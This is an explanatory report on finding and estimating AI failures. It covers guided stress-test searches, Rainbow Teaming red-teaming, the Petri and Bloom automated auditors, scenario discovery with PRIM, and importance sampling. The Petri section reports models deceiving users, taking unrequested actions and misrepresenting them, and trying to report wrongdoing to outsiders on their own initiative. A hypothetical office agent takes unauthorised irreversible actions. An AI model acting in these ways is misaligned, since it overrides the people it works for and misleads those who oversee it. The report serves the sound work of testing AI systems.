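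Adaptive stress testing suits a system with a simulator that people can restart and replay, a usable miss distance, and a reasonable model of how probable the disturbances are. A copy of the office systems would meet the first requirement. Miss distance is harder to define because there is no obvious way to measure how close an agent came to sending a contract to a stranger. The firm could score a message drafted but not sent as closer to failure than one never drafted, but such a scale is partly guesswork. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 two-aircraft starting positions were safe or the search had missed a failure.

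### Learning from weaker versions

Without a miss distance, a search gets almost no information until it finds its first failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind addressed this problem by learning from systems that fail more often. They worked with two kinds of program trained by trial and error. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a simulated human body upright and failed if it fell.

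The programs had failed often in early training, and the researchers trained a neural network on records of those failures. The network predicted how likely a program was to fail from a given starting condition, such as the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. To test a finished program, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the program only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. They tested five finished programs of each kind.

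| Simulated task | Typical runs to find a failure, random testing | Typical runs, guided search | Reduction in runs | Time, random testing | Time, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Keeping a body upright | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

These figures are medians, and the guided times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the body. Random testing of the body would have needed over 300,000 runs, more than its developers had used to train it, for a 95% chance of finding a single failure. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the body-control program. After 500,000 random runs, 36 of them had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The guided method, combined with importance sampling to estimate each version's failure rate,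 picked a version that was more than three times as reliable.

They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the body, this took a median of about 10,000 runs to find a failure, and with one program it found none. A program can learn to handle the situations it failed in without losing the underlying weakness. AI developers face the same risk when they train a model on the failures that testers report and then retest it on those failures.

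The guided method relies on weaker versions failing in ways related to the finished one, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it will not be enough if the failures look nothing alike. It suits a filter or monitor that changes gradually between versions. The office firm could train a predictor on the agent's failures with the filter switched off, then use it to choose tests with the filter on. The method is less suitable when a new model can do something its predecessors could not. Records of agents that had never cooperated would not have helped anyone predict the message boards behind the Hugging Face incident.

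### Searches that reward variety

For a language model, a test condition can be any piece of text. Testers often use a second language model to write new queries, keep those that produce the most harmful answers, and rewrite them to make them more effective. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the search selects queries only by how harmful the answers are, it can keep selecting one successful family of attacks. Developers who fix that weakness may then believe the model is safe when other attacks could still work.

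*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) introduced a search that rewards variety as well as harm. The tester builds a grid from features of the queries, such as the type of harm and the style of the attack. Each cell holds the most effective query found so far with that combination of features. In each round, a program takes a query from the grid and picks a cell to fill. A language model rewrites the query to fit that cell, and a filter rejects rewrites that are too close to the original. The model under test answers the new query. A judge model compares that answer with the one produced by the cell's current query and keeps the more effective query.

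The search can fill a hard cell by adapting a query from an easier one. According to the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a query that works for one type of harm may work for another after small changes. The variety of queries also helps developers fix the failures, because safety training needs examples of many different attacks.

Later work changed parts of this loop. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original for keeping only one query per cell and for comparing queries in pairs, which is slow and makes little use of how effective each query was. *Incremental Speciation* replaces the grid with groups of queries that have similar text and breeds new queries within neighbouring groups, so nobody has to decide in advance which differences matter.

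*Manifold of Failure* (2026) started its search with 100 queries and ran it for 15,000 rounds. It gave four other search methods the same number of queries for comparison. A language model placed each query in the grid, and each answer received a score for how far it departed from safe behaviour. A cell counted as a distinct weakness if its score was above 0.5.

The paper also reports the sum of the scores over all filled cells, a standard measure in this field. A search that fills ten cells with scores of 0.9 and one that fills thirty cells with scores of 0.3 both have a sum of 9, but the first has found ten weaknesses and the second has found none above the threshold. The number of cells above the threshold is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know what to repair.

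Variety-seeking search is the right choice when a developer suspects that a measure has several weaknesses and wants examples of each. It is a poor way to estimate how often users will encounter those weaknesses, because it gives unusual and common queries equal weight.

### Automated auditors

Grid searches of this kind mostly vary single queries, but an agent can go wrong after dozens of steps. Testers used to build a separate artificial environment for each situation and read the results themselves. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a tool that uses language models to do most of this work.

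To use the tool described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. One model, the auditor, plays the user and the environment by writing messages, inventing tools for the model under test and making up their results. If an approach isn't working, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then extracts the important passages from the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed instructions.

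Anthropic tried this on 14 models with 111 instructions. Five models each served as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best results overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic considered concerning.

The transcripts also showed that some models, when they found apparent wrongdoing in a simulated company, tried to report it to outsiders. To find out why, the researchers changed one condition at a time. Models were more likely to try to report when they were working independently and when the company's leaders were involved. Some tried even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. This is a good use of an automated auditor because a broad search found the odd behavior and a controlled experiment then partly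 explained it.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) expanded the set to 181 instructions. With two auditors and three judges, each model went through 362 conversations and received 1,086 sets of scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions that nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them. The new version also added a program that makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible before the model under test sees it. This made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some models missed them. A lower score can therefore mean that a model never noticed the opportunity, so testers need to check that each run reached the condition they wanted to try.

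In May 2026, Anthropic handed its AI testing tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it did this to make the tool independent, which matters because Anthropic's models were among the best performers in its own tests. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the model under test separately. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs audits inside real coding products to make the audits more realistic.

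The new version also includes Bloom, a tool that Anthropic had developed separately. Petri users supply the situations to test, whereas Bloom users only describe a behaviour, such as flattery. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the program turns this description into seed instructions and scoring rules, then passes them to Petri's auditor and judge. Researchers check a small sample of the generated tests before running many of them on several models. Anthropic asks researchers to always report Bloom's settings with its scores, because the settings determine which tests it writes. Bloom is better for measuring a behaviour that people already worry about, and Petri is better for exploring situations where nobody knows what will happen.

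Both tools need people to supply the starting ideas. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch, though good at producing variations. It later advised trying new instructions on older models too, because they misbehave more readily, which makes it quick to check whether an instruction can provoke misbehavior. This is an informal version of Uesato and colleagues' method.

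Automated audits are also hard to repeat exactly. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* explains that by default the auditor invents a new environment for each run. If the agent in the office example fails once in a long task and passes in a short one, the difference could come from the length or from a document the auditor invented. The firm would have to keep the documents and tools the same to compare the two runs.

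### Starting from accident records

Accident records give a search realistic places to start. Parashar and Fan used a US government database of 2,295 crashes that involved automated vehicles. They dropped 384 records with redacted descriptions, then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles had been going straight or turning, because their simulator could reproduce those easily.

Each record has fixed categories, such as the type of road, and a written description of what happened. Parashar and Fan sorted the 235 crashes into 20 groups by both kinds of information and built one simulation for each group. A language model first rewrote a description to suit the simulator, then chose starting positions, speeds and the other car's behaviour. If the simulated car did not crash, the model adjusted these values once to bring the two vehicles closer together.

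In 17 of the 20 simulations, the road, the movements and the presence of road works all matched the records. Four simulations produced a collision immediately, and the adjustment narrowed the gap in 14 of the other 16. All four immediate collisions occurred in simulations with road works, where the car often hit the traffic cones. One of the four was found by luck, because the language model had added road works that were not in the record. Only 9 of the 235 real crashes involved road works, so a random sample of 20 records would probably have included one or none. Grouping the records first put three of these crashes among the 20.

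The experiment shows that the method can produce usable tests, but it provides little evidence about commercial self-driving cars, since the driver was a simple program supplied with the simulator. Gaps in the records also carry over into the tests, and the method adds others. Parashar and Fan left out nearly nine in ten of the crashes that had a description, including any in which a car was reversing. When a description contained no useful detail, the language model invented a plausible crash.

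Other researchers have tried to stay closer to the original accidents. *TRACE* (2026) uses the recorded location of a crash to help reconstruct it, and accepts only reports that also describe the road and the vehicles' movements. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to reproduce how drivers form an intention, notice a danger and react. It compares the resulting reaction times and braking with those in real crashes.

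Rebuilding accidents is a good first step for any system with a record of failures. An AI developer could rebuild the incidents METR has documented. This would take more judgement than rebuilding car accidents, because there is no standard form for recording an AI agent's equivalents of road type and direction of travel.

### How searches mislead

Searches often return failures that are too improbable to matter. Lee and colleagues' search included a penalty for unlikely disturbances, but many of the near collisions it found still required pilots to fly in ways they almost never do. In some encounters, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. The simulator left out the early warnings that make such blunders rarer, so even the low probabilities it gave them were too high. The penalty also ignored how likely the aircraft's starting positions were, and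 in one case the researchers doubted that aircraft could have reached those positions.

Testers can check a failure by estimating the probability of the whole path to it, including the start, and by showing the path to people who know how the system is used. The office firm could check its logs to see how often each condition occurs, but this doesn't work for conditions that an attacker creates. An attacker could plant a document tomorrow even if no such document has ever appeared in the logs, so the firm should estimate how much effort and knowledge the attack would take. If people disagree about the probability, the firm should keep the failure on the list until it compares its options.

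A search also cannot find failures outside the conditions it can vary. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models that grade the steps of another model's reasoning, using five ways of making a wrong solution look right and five amounts of each. Filling all 25 cells of this grid would cover only a tiny part of the ways a solution can mislead, and the paper limits its claims to the grid.

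To check whether a search misses some kinds of failure, a firm can collect failures that the search did not use, such as incidents at other companies, and see whether it could have produced them. A search that varies only one agent's task, for example, could never reproduce a failure that needs two agents. The firm can also plant a fault, such as secretly removing the approval step for one type of action, and see whether the search finds it. It can also run ordinary random tests alongside the guided search. Uesato and colleagues point out that splitting the effort evenly between the two at most doubles the testing needed to find a failure compared with random testing alone, even if the guided search is useless.

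Many of the failures on a long list may have the same cause. The 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X came from 10 starting positions. A grid does not fully solve this problem, because one weakness can cause failures in several cells. For example, a filter that fails in every very long conversation will fail in the separate cells for long conversations about fraud, theft and weapons. The best test is to repair the apparent cause of one failure and rerun the other cases. Any failures that disappear probably had the same cause. If the repair would take too long, the firm can change one condition at a time in each case and group the cases by which change stops the failure.

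Finally, a search can exploit mistakes by the judge. Random testing runs into these mistakes at their normal rate, but a search returns to whatever scored well before. If a certain phrase makes the judge report harm where there is none, the results can fill up with that phrase. The judges in Anthropic's first Petri experiment had noticeable quirks. GPT-5 rated the behavior of some OpenAI models more favorably than the other judges did, and o4-mini gave mostly extreme scores. The auditor can make mistakes too. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the model under test in about 10% of conversations.

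The firm should therefore rescore the failures with a second judge that was not used in the search, preferably from another company, and have people read a random sample. If they read 50 of 500 reported failures and find that 20 are false, then roughly 200 of the 500 are probably false, with a 95% range of about 140 to 270. They should also read some of the runs the judge passed, because a search steered by the judge will avoid any failure the judge cannot recognise. They will need to read more of these, since missed failures are usually rarer than false alarms. If they read 300 randomly chosen passed runs and find no missed failures, the 3/*n* rule lets them conclude only that the judge missed failures in fewer than about 1% of the runs it passed.

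## Describing where failures cluster

Suppose the firm has run Package B, the output filter plus the automated monitor, on 1,000 test tasks spread evenly over its three factors. After it removes the false alarms, 80 runs (8%) remain in which the agent took an unauthorised action that nobody could undo. Few managers will read 80 transcripts before deciding whether to buy the package, but they could act on a summary such as "it often fails when the task is long and the agent runs into several tool errors". Scenario discovery uses statistical algorithms to produce such a summary from the transcripts.

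The algorithm compares failed cases with successful ones, so it needs evenly spread runs like these. If it were applied to the results of a steered search, it would mostly describe which cases the search had covered.

### Origins in long-term planning

Planners have traditionally written scenarios as stories about the future and then asked how a plan would fare in each. The opposite approach works backwards from the results of many model runs. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) traces this approach to RAND in the early 2000s. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied it to water management in California.

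The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), came from statistics. Friedman and Fisher introduced it in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999) to find combinations of inputs that go with unusually high values of some output, and to describe them in simple rules. In 2008, Lempert and colleagues compared it with decision trees and proposed judging scenarios by their coverage, density and interpretability. Bryant introduced a software package for the method in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (2009). *Thinking inside the box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) made the user's judgement part of the procedure and added a test for limits that arise by chance.

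### Coverage, density and interpretability

The first two criteria are simple fractions:

- Coverage = failures inside the scenario ÷ all failures
- Density = failures inside the scenario ÷ all cases inside the scenario

Suppose 80 of the firm's 1,000 runs are failures, and a scenario contains 120 of the runs, including 60 of the failures. The scenario's coverage is 60/80, or 75%, and its density is 60/120, or 50%. Machine-learning researchers call coverage "recall" and density "precision".

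Coverage and density are each easy to maximise alone. A scenario that contains all 1,000 runs has 100% coverage but only 8% density, while one drawn tightly around a single failed run has 100% density but just over 1% coverage. Failures usually thin out towards the edges of a cluster, so widening the limits brings in more successes than failures. In the example, wider limits might take in 200 runs, 68 of them failures, which would raise coverage to 85% and lower density to 34%.

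The best compromise depends on what the firm will do with the scenario. If it plans to bar the agent from tasks that fit the description, the narrower scenario would block 60 harmless runs to prevent 60 failures. The wider one would prevent eight more failures but block another 72 harmless runs. If the firm only wants to know where to look for the cause, it may prefer a small scenario with a high density. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) treats the criteria as separate goals for an optimisation program and leaves the choice between them to the user.

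Interpretability has no agreed formula. Analysts usually count the scenarios and the factors each one limits, and treat fewer as better. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice from the planning literature to use no more than three or four scenarios, each built on two or three uncertainties. Interpretability conflicts with the other criteria, because ten small scenarios could capture nearly every failure at high density but be too many to remember. These counts are only a stand-in for whether people understand the result. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, went beyond counting and evaluated scenarios through behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers.

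Coverage and density don't predict how often failures will occur in real use. The firm spread its tests evenly between 10 and 400 steps, but most of its real tasks may be short. A density of 50% means that half of the test runs in a given set of conditions failed, but it doesn't measure how often those conditions will occur.

### How the Patient Rule Induction Method works

PRIM begins with a box that contains every case and trims it from the outside:

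1. For each factor, consider removing the 5% of cases with the lowest values, or the 5% with the highest.
2. For each possible cut, calculate the density of the cases that would remain.
3. Make the cut that leaves the highest density.
4. Repeat until the box contains too few cases to judge.
5. Add thin slices back where this improves the box, in case earlier cuts removed too much.
6. Choose one of the boxes produced along the way.

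With three factors, the firm has six possible cuts in each round. The 50 shortest tasks contain no failures, so removing them raises the density from 8% to 80/950, or 8.42%. The 50 runs with the fewest tool errors contain two failures, so removing them would raise it only to 78/950, or 8.21%. If the other four cuts raise the density even less, the algorithm removes the 50 shortest tasks and starts again with the remaining 950 runs.

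Each cut removes only 5% of the remaining runs, so it takes about 41 cuts to shrink the box from 1,000 runs to 120. The method is called patient because it works in such small steps. A bad cut of 5% does limited damage, whereas a method that makes large cuts has few chances to recover from a bad one. The user sets the size of the cuts, and R-universe's *Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)*, a software manual, describes smaller ones as more patient. But a 1% slice of the original 1,000 runs would contain only ten runs and, on average, less than one failure, which would give the algorithm very little evidence for choosing where to cut.

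Suppose the firm settles on a box defined by more than 270 steps and at least seven tool errors. It contains 120 runs, 60 of which failed. The box sets no limit on the share of untrusted text because limiting it did not help. The firm then sets those 120 runs aside and repeats the procedure on the other 880, which include 20 failures. It finds that 12 of those 20 occurred in the 40 runs where more than about 57% of the text came from untrusted documents.

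| Scenario | Runs | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task and several tool errors | 120 | 60 | 50% | 75% |
| Mostly untrusted text | 40 | 12 | 30% | 15% |
| The two scenarios combined | 160 | 72 | 45% | 90% |
| All other runs | 840 | 8 | 1% | 10% |

Eight failures remain unexplained. Their rate, 0.95%, is just below the firm's 1% limit for any combination of conditions, but with so few failures the true rate could be as high as 1.9%. Eight transcripts are few enough to read closely. If, for example, five of them involve two folders with the same name, the firm has found a factor missing from its table.

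The 60 successful runs inside the first box also need an explanation. The agent may fail about half the time whenever it faces those conditions, in which case no description could have a much higher density. Alternatively, a factor the firm did not record may separate the failures from the successes. To find out, the firm could run each of 20 tasks from the box ten times with the same settings. If every task fails in about half its runs, chance is the better explanation. If some tasks always fail and others never do, the firm should look for the difference between them.

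*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the free software EMA Workbench, gives an example from an energy model. A box containing 11% of all cases captured 76% of the cases of interest (its coverage), and 72% of the cases in the box were of interest (its density). The box was limited to cases where the supply of biomass was low, its price was high, and demand responded only weakly to price. Most people could understand that description without seeing the data.

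### Decision trees and slanted boundaries

A decision tree splits all the cases in two at one value of one factor, such as 250 steps, and then splits each part again. Each split separates failures from successes as cleanly as possible. The best-known version is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). Every case ends up in exactly one region, so a tree describes the safe conditions as well as the dangerous ones. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025), trees often achieve better coverage and density than PRIM, but they may need too many regions to be useful in policy work.

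Ter Horst and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They spread 10,000 points evenly over two factors and marked those inside a shape, either a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees or a barbell, as cases of interest. They also relabelled some points just outside each shape, because the edge of a real failure region is rarely sharp. The third method they tested was a tree called HHCART(D), which can make slanted cuts.

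| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

No method is best on coverage and density alone, but Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice for scenario discovery, mainly because its results are simpler and the user can choose among many boxes. A slanted cut limits a weighted sum of several factors, which is hard to explain to anyone outside the project. However, the comparison covers only two shapes, and the researchers picked PRIM's boxes by hand in a test where they could see the true shape, which an analyst with 30 factors could not do.

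Slanted boundaries are likely with AI agents. If the office agent tends to fail when the number of steps multiplied by the number of tool errors reaches 2,000, it tends to fail at five errors in a 400-step task and at eight in a 250-step task. A box with straight sides can only approximate that boundary. The firm can add "steps multiplied by errors" as a factor and run the algorithm again on the same 1,000 cases, without running new tests. The firm would need a reason to suspect that combination, since there are endless others to try.

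### Finding scenarios with fewer runs

PRIM estimates each slice's failure rate from the few cases in it. The standard error of a failure rate μ estimated from *n* cases is √(μ(1 − μ)/*n*), which is 3.8 percentage points for a rate of 8% and a slice of 50 runs. Such a slice would contain four failures on average, but about 23% of the time it would contain two or fewer by chance. The problem gets worse as the box shrinks, because a 5% slice of a 150-run box contains only seven or eight runs. A few unlucky slices can lead PRIM to shrink the box in the wrong direction.

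More tests would help, but each run of an agent costs money. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, proposed an intermediate step, which they later named REDS. They first train a random forest on the cases they have. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data, and is usually accurate but too complicated for people to read. They then draw many new combinations of conditions, use the forest to predict the outcome of each, and apply PRIM to the predictions to produce a description people can read.

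Slices can now contain thousands of cases, so chance hardly affects the result, but the forest's mistakes carry over into it. The method improves accuracy if the forest's typical error for a slice is smaller than the standard error from the real runs, which was 3.8 points in the example. Arzamasov and Böhm tested the method on simulations of an electrical grid and on 32 mathematical functions. It needed 75% fewer simulation runs on average to get results as good as PRIM's.

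That saving would cut the firm's 1,000 runs to 250, but it probably would not hold here. At a failure rate of 8%, the 250 runs would contain about 20 failures, and only about three would come from tasks with mostly untrusted text, which is too few for a forest to learn much from. The statistical argument for the method also assumes that the same conditions always produce the same result, although the researchers tested the effect of noise separately. The firm could still use the forest to propose a box and then test real tasks inside it.

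Torres Lahoz and colleagues also save tests, but by a different method. They start with an even design, run PRIM, and place each new test inside the current box or at its edge, where one more result is most useful. They also report a rule of thumb that the number of runs in the first design, raised to the power of one over the number of factors, should be at least 1.5 to 3. For the firm's 1,000 runs, this value is 10 with three factors, about 2 with ten, and about 1.3 with 30, which is too low.

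### Checking for chance findings

An algorithm that tries thousands of cuts will find a box dense with failures even in random data. The simplest check is to hold back some cases, or run new ones, and see whether the box is still dense with failures. Another 500 evenly spread runs should put about 60 runs and 30 failures in the firm's first scenario. If only eight of the 60 failed, the original density was mostly luck. The second scenario would get only about 20 of the new runs, and six failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 54%. For a small scenario, the firm should run its new tests inside the box. With 200 runs there, it would know the failure rate to within about six percentage points.

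Resampling shows how much the limits depend on chance. The firm draws 1,000 runs at random from its original 1,000, allowing duplicates, applies PRIM to them, and repeats this 100 times. If the limit on task length usually falls between 250 and 290 steps, the firm can justify a figure of about 270. If it ranges from 120 to 380, the firm can say only that longer tasks are worse. Arzamasov and Böhm call stability across resamples "consistency" and suggest using it as a fourth criterion.

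Resampling can also improve the box. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* describes a version of PRIM that repeats the analysis with randomly chosen factors and combines the results. In three cases from earlier studies, this version's boxes performed better on new data than ordinary PRIM's.

Bryant and Lempert's significance test checks one limit at a time. To test the limit on tool errors, the firm removes it and looks at all the runs with more than 270 steps. Suppose there are 333 of these and 66 failed, or about 20%. If tool errors made no difference, 120 of those runs would contain about 24 failures. A count of 60 would be practically impossible, so the firm keeps the limit.

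PRIM might also suggest a weak limit, such as "at least 50 steps" for the second scenario. This would remove four successful runs and raise the density from 30% to 33%. If task length made no difference there, 36 runs would still contain 12 or more failures about 40% of the time, so the firm should drop the limit.

Statisticians call the results of this test "quasi-p-values" because the algorithm has already picked the most promising limits from the same data, so the test understates the risk of a chance finding. A stricter version repeats the whole search on scrambled results. The firm keeps the settings of all 1,000 runs, assigns the 80 failures to them at random, and runs PRIM. It does this 100 times. If many of the scrambled sets produce a box with 40 runs and 12 failures, the second scenario is no evidence of a pattern.

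### From transport plans to image recognition

Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, describes applying scenario discovery to a 2016 transport plan for the Sacramento region in California. The plan combined transport investments with more compact growth, and the region's planning agency wanted it to meet goals for mobility, fairness and greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. Lempert and his co-workers fitted a simple model to the agency's travel model so they could test the plan in many possible futures. They labelled each future by whether the plan met all its goals.

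Three factors best separated success from failure: the fuel efficiency of cars, how strongly driving responds to economic growth, and how strongly it responds to the cost of driving. All three are largely outside a regional agency's control. The agency can watch these factors, but the finding is only as reliable as the simple model behind it, which could not reveal weaknesses that depended on details it left out.

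Researchers have applied similar methods to machine learning. In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, Neelofar and Aleti (2022) studied 28,946 simulated tests of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In 12,930 of them, the car crashed or came too close to something. Each test had 61 recorded features, such as the weather and the speed of the nearest obstacle. The researchers discarded features that nearly duplicated others or had little relation to the outcome, grouped the rest, and used the most informative ones to draw a two-dimensional map with safe tests towards one end and unsafe tests towards the other. Empty areas on the map show testers which kinds of situation they have not tried.

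Discarding features one at a time is risky when failures have several causes. The high costs in the Southern California water plan arose only when three conditions coincided, and a factor like that can be weakly related to the outcome on its own. PRIM is less prone to this problem because it evaluates each cut within the current box, so a factor can become important after the algorithm has restricted another. It can still miss a factor that has no visible effect until two others are at extreme values.

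In image recognition, the equivalent of a scenario is a "slice", a group of images that share certain attributes. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera cite programs that were supposed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but relied on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The programs often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who had not yet been treated and most needed the diagnosis. Averaging the results over all patients would hide these failures.

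Collevati and colleagues generated artificial pictures of vehicles and arranged the training data so that an object detector would do badly on certain combinations of attributes. They therefore knew where its failures should be. They then gave a rule-learning program a description of each picture, labelled by whether the detector had got it wrong. The program produced readable rules that described the planted weaknesses. When the researchers generated more training pictures to match the rules, the detector made considerably fewer errors. The experiment was easy in one respect, because the vehicles came with a fixed list of attributes such as colour, size and material.

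### Factors for text

A language model's input has no such list. The office firm avoided this problem by choosing three factors it could count, but a document's wording may cause a failure, and nobody can rank documents by wording from lowest to highest.

Where possible, testers should set the factors themselves when they write the tests. They can write the same request in five languages, or with and without a deadline, and record which version each test used. The grid in *Rainbow Teaming* already sorts queries by type of harm and style of attack, and a set of tests could be spread evenly across both factors. Because the tester assigns each factor's value independently of everything else, a difference in failure rates points to the factor itself rather than to something that accompanies it.

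For text that already exists, such as the firm's logs, people or another model can add labels by answering fixed questions, such as whether a document contains an instruction or a request mentions a senior colleague. Collevati and colleagues describe several tools built on related ideas. Premise looks for combinations of features that explain the errors of programs that classify text. SSD-LLM has a model write captions for images, then uses a language model to summarise what kinds of image the collection contains. In AdaVision, a language model suggests groups of images that might cause errors, and a person decides which to pursue.

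Labelling makes the algorithms usable, but mistakes in the labels can make a strong pattern look moderate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents contain a hidden instruction, and the agent fails on 40 of those and on 40 of the other 900. With perfect labels, "contains a hidden instruction" has a density of 40% and a coverage of 50%. If the labelling model misses a fifth of the instructions and wrongly flags a tenth of the other documents, it will mark 170 documents, of which about 36 led to failures, and the density will fall to 21%. People should also label a random sample, and the firm should drop any question where their labels often differ from the model's.

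Labels are also so easy to produce that people may use too many. If a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about each document and none of the answers is related to failure, about five questions will still pass a significance test at the 5% level. So will about 250 of the 4,950 possible pairs of questions. The risk of false positives is greater if someone wrote the questions after reading the failures. The firm can have a model read half of the transcripts and propose questions, then test the questions on the other half. Whoever labels the text should not see whether the run failed, because knowing this can influence the answers.

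Even accurate labels from logs can mislead. Arzamasov (2020), in *Comprehensible and Robust Knowledge Discovery from Small Datasets*, describes a medical model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Their risk was lower because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that trusted the model and stopped doing this could have caused deaths. In the same way, tasks with outside documents might look safer in the office firm's logs only because employees watched them more closely.

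If a label seems to explain failures, the firm can test this by taking 200 documents, writing a second version of each that differs only in the labeled feature, and running the agent on both. This works well for a hidden instruction, which the firm can delete without changing anything else. It works less well for an urgent tone, because rewriting a document's tone usually changes its length and content too.

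## Estimating how often rare failures will occur

A scenario describes the conditions in which a package tends to fail, but the firm also needs to know how often failures will occur in use. Many will be too rare to count in any test it can afford. Some are rare because the model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request a thousand times before it complies. Others are rare because a query that reliably makes the model fail may arrive only once in a million queries. Researchers have developed ways to estimate both probabilities with far fewer tests than counting failures would take.

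### Asking one question 10,000 times

Testers often record a single "greedy" answer to each query, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares this practice with repeated sampling. The researchers asked five small language models 313 harmful questions, without trying to trick them, and collected one greedy answer and 10,000 randomly sampled ones to each question. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

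| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of questions that the model answered at least once in 10,000 attempts, so it doesn't show that the model usually complies. But a test using greedy decoding would rate this model and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe, and it would miss most of the questions that either model sometimes answers.

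Counting questions with at least one harmful answer also makes the result sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if the model never misbehaved. Olmo-3-7B's result suggests that the judge's false alarm rate was lower, at most about one in 50,000 if false alarms were spread evenly over the questions. At that rate, the judge would flag about 18% of the questions for any model through false alarms alone, far fewer than the 74% it flagged for Llama-3.1-8B.

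### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 questions means generating more than 3 million answers per model. Importance sampling needs fewer, because the tester samples from a distribution in which harmful answers are common and then reweights the results.

Call the model under test the target. It gives an answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*). Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. The chance of a harmful answer is then a sum over all possible answers:

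P = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

Now take another model, the proposal, which gives the same answers with different probabilities *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

This is an average over the proposal's answers, in which each harmful answer has the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). To estimate it, the tester samples answers from the proposal, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by the number of samples. A harmful answer that the proposal gives 2,000 times as often as the target does has a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

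If the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing none. A proposal that gives harmful answers 20% of the time will produce about 100 in 500 samples. Their weights average 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so they add up to about 0.05. Dividing that by 500 gives the target's rate of 0.0001. If all the weights were equal, the typical error would be about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million answers for the same precision.

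Weights usually vary, which reduces the saving. Suppose one of the 100 harmful answers has a weight of 0.02 and the others have weights of 0.0003. The estimate is still about 0.0001, but that one answer accounts for 40% of it. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², gives about 6, so the 100 harmful answers are about as informative as six with equal weights.

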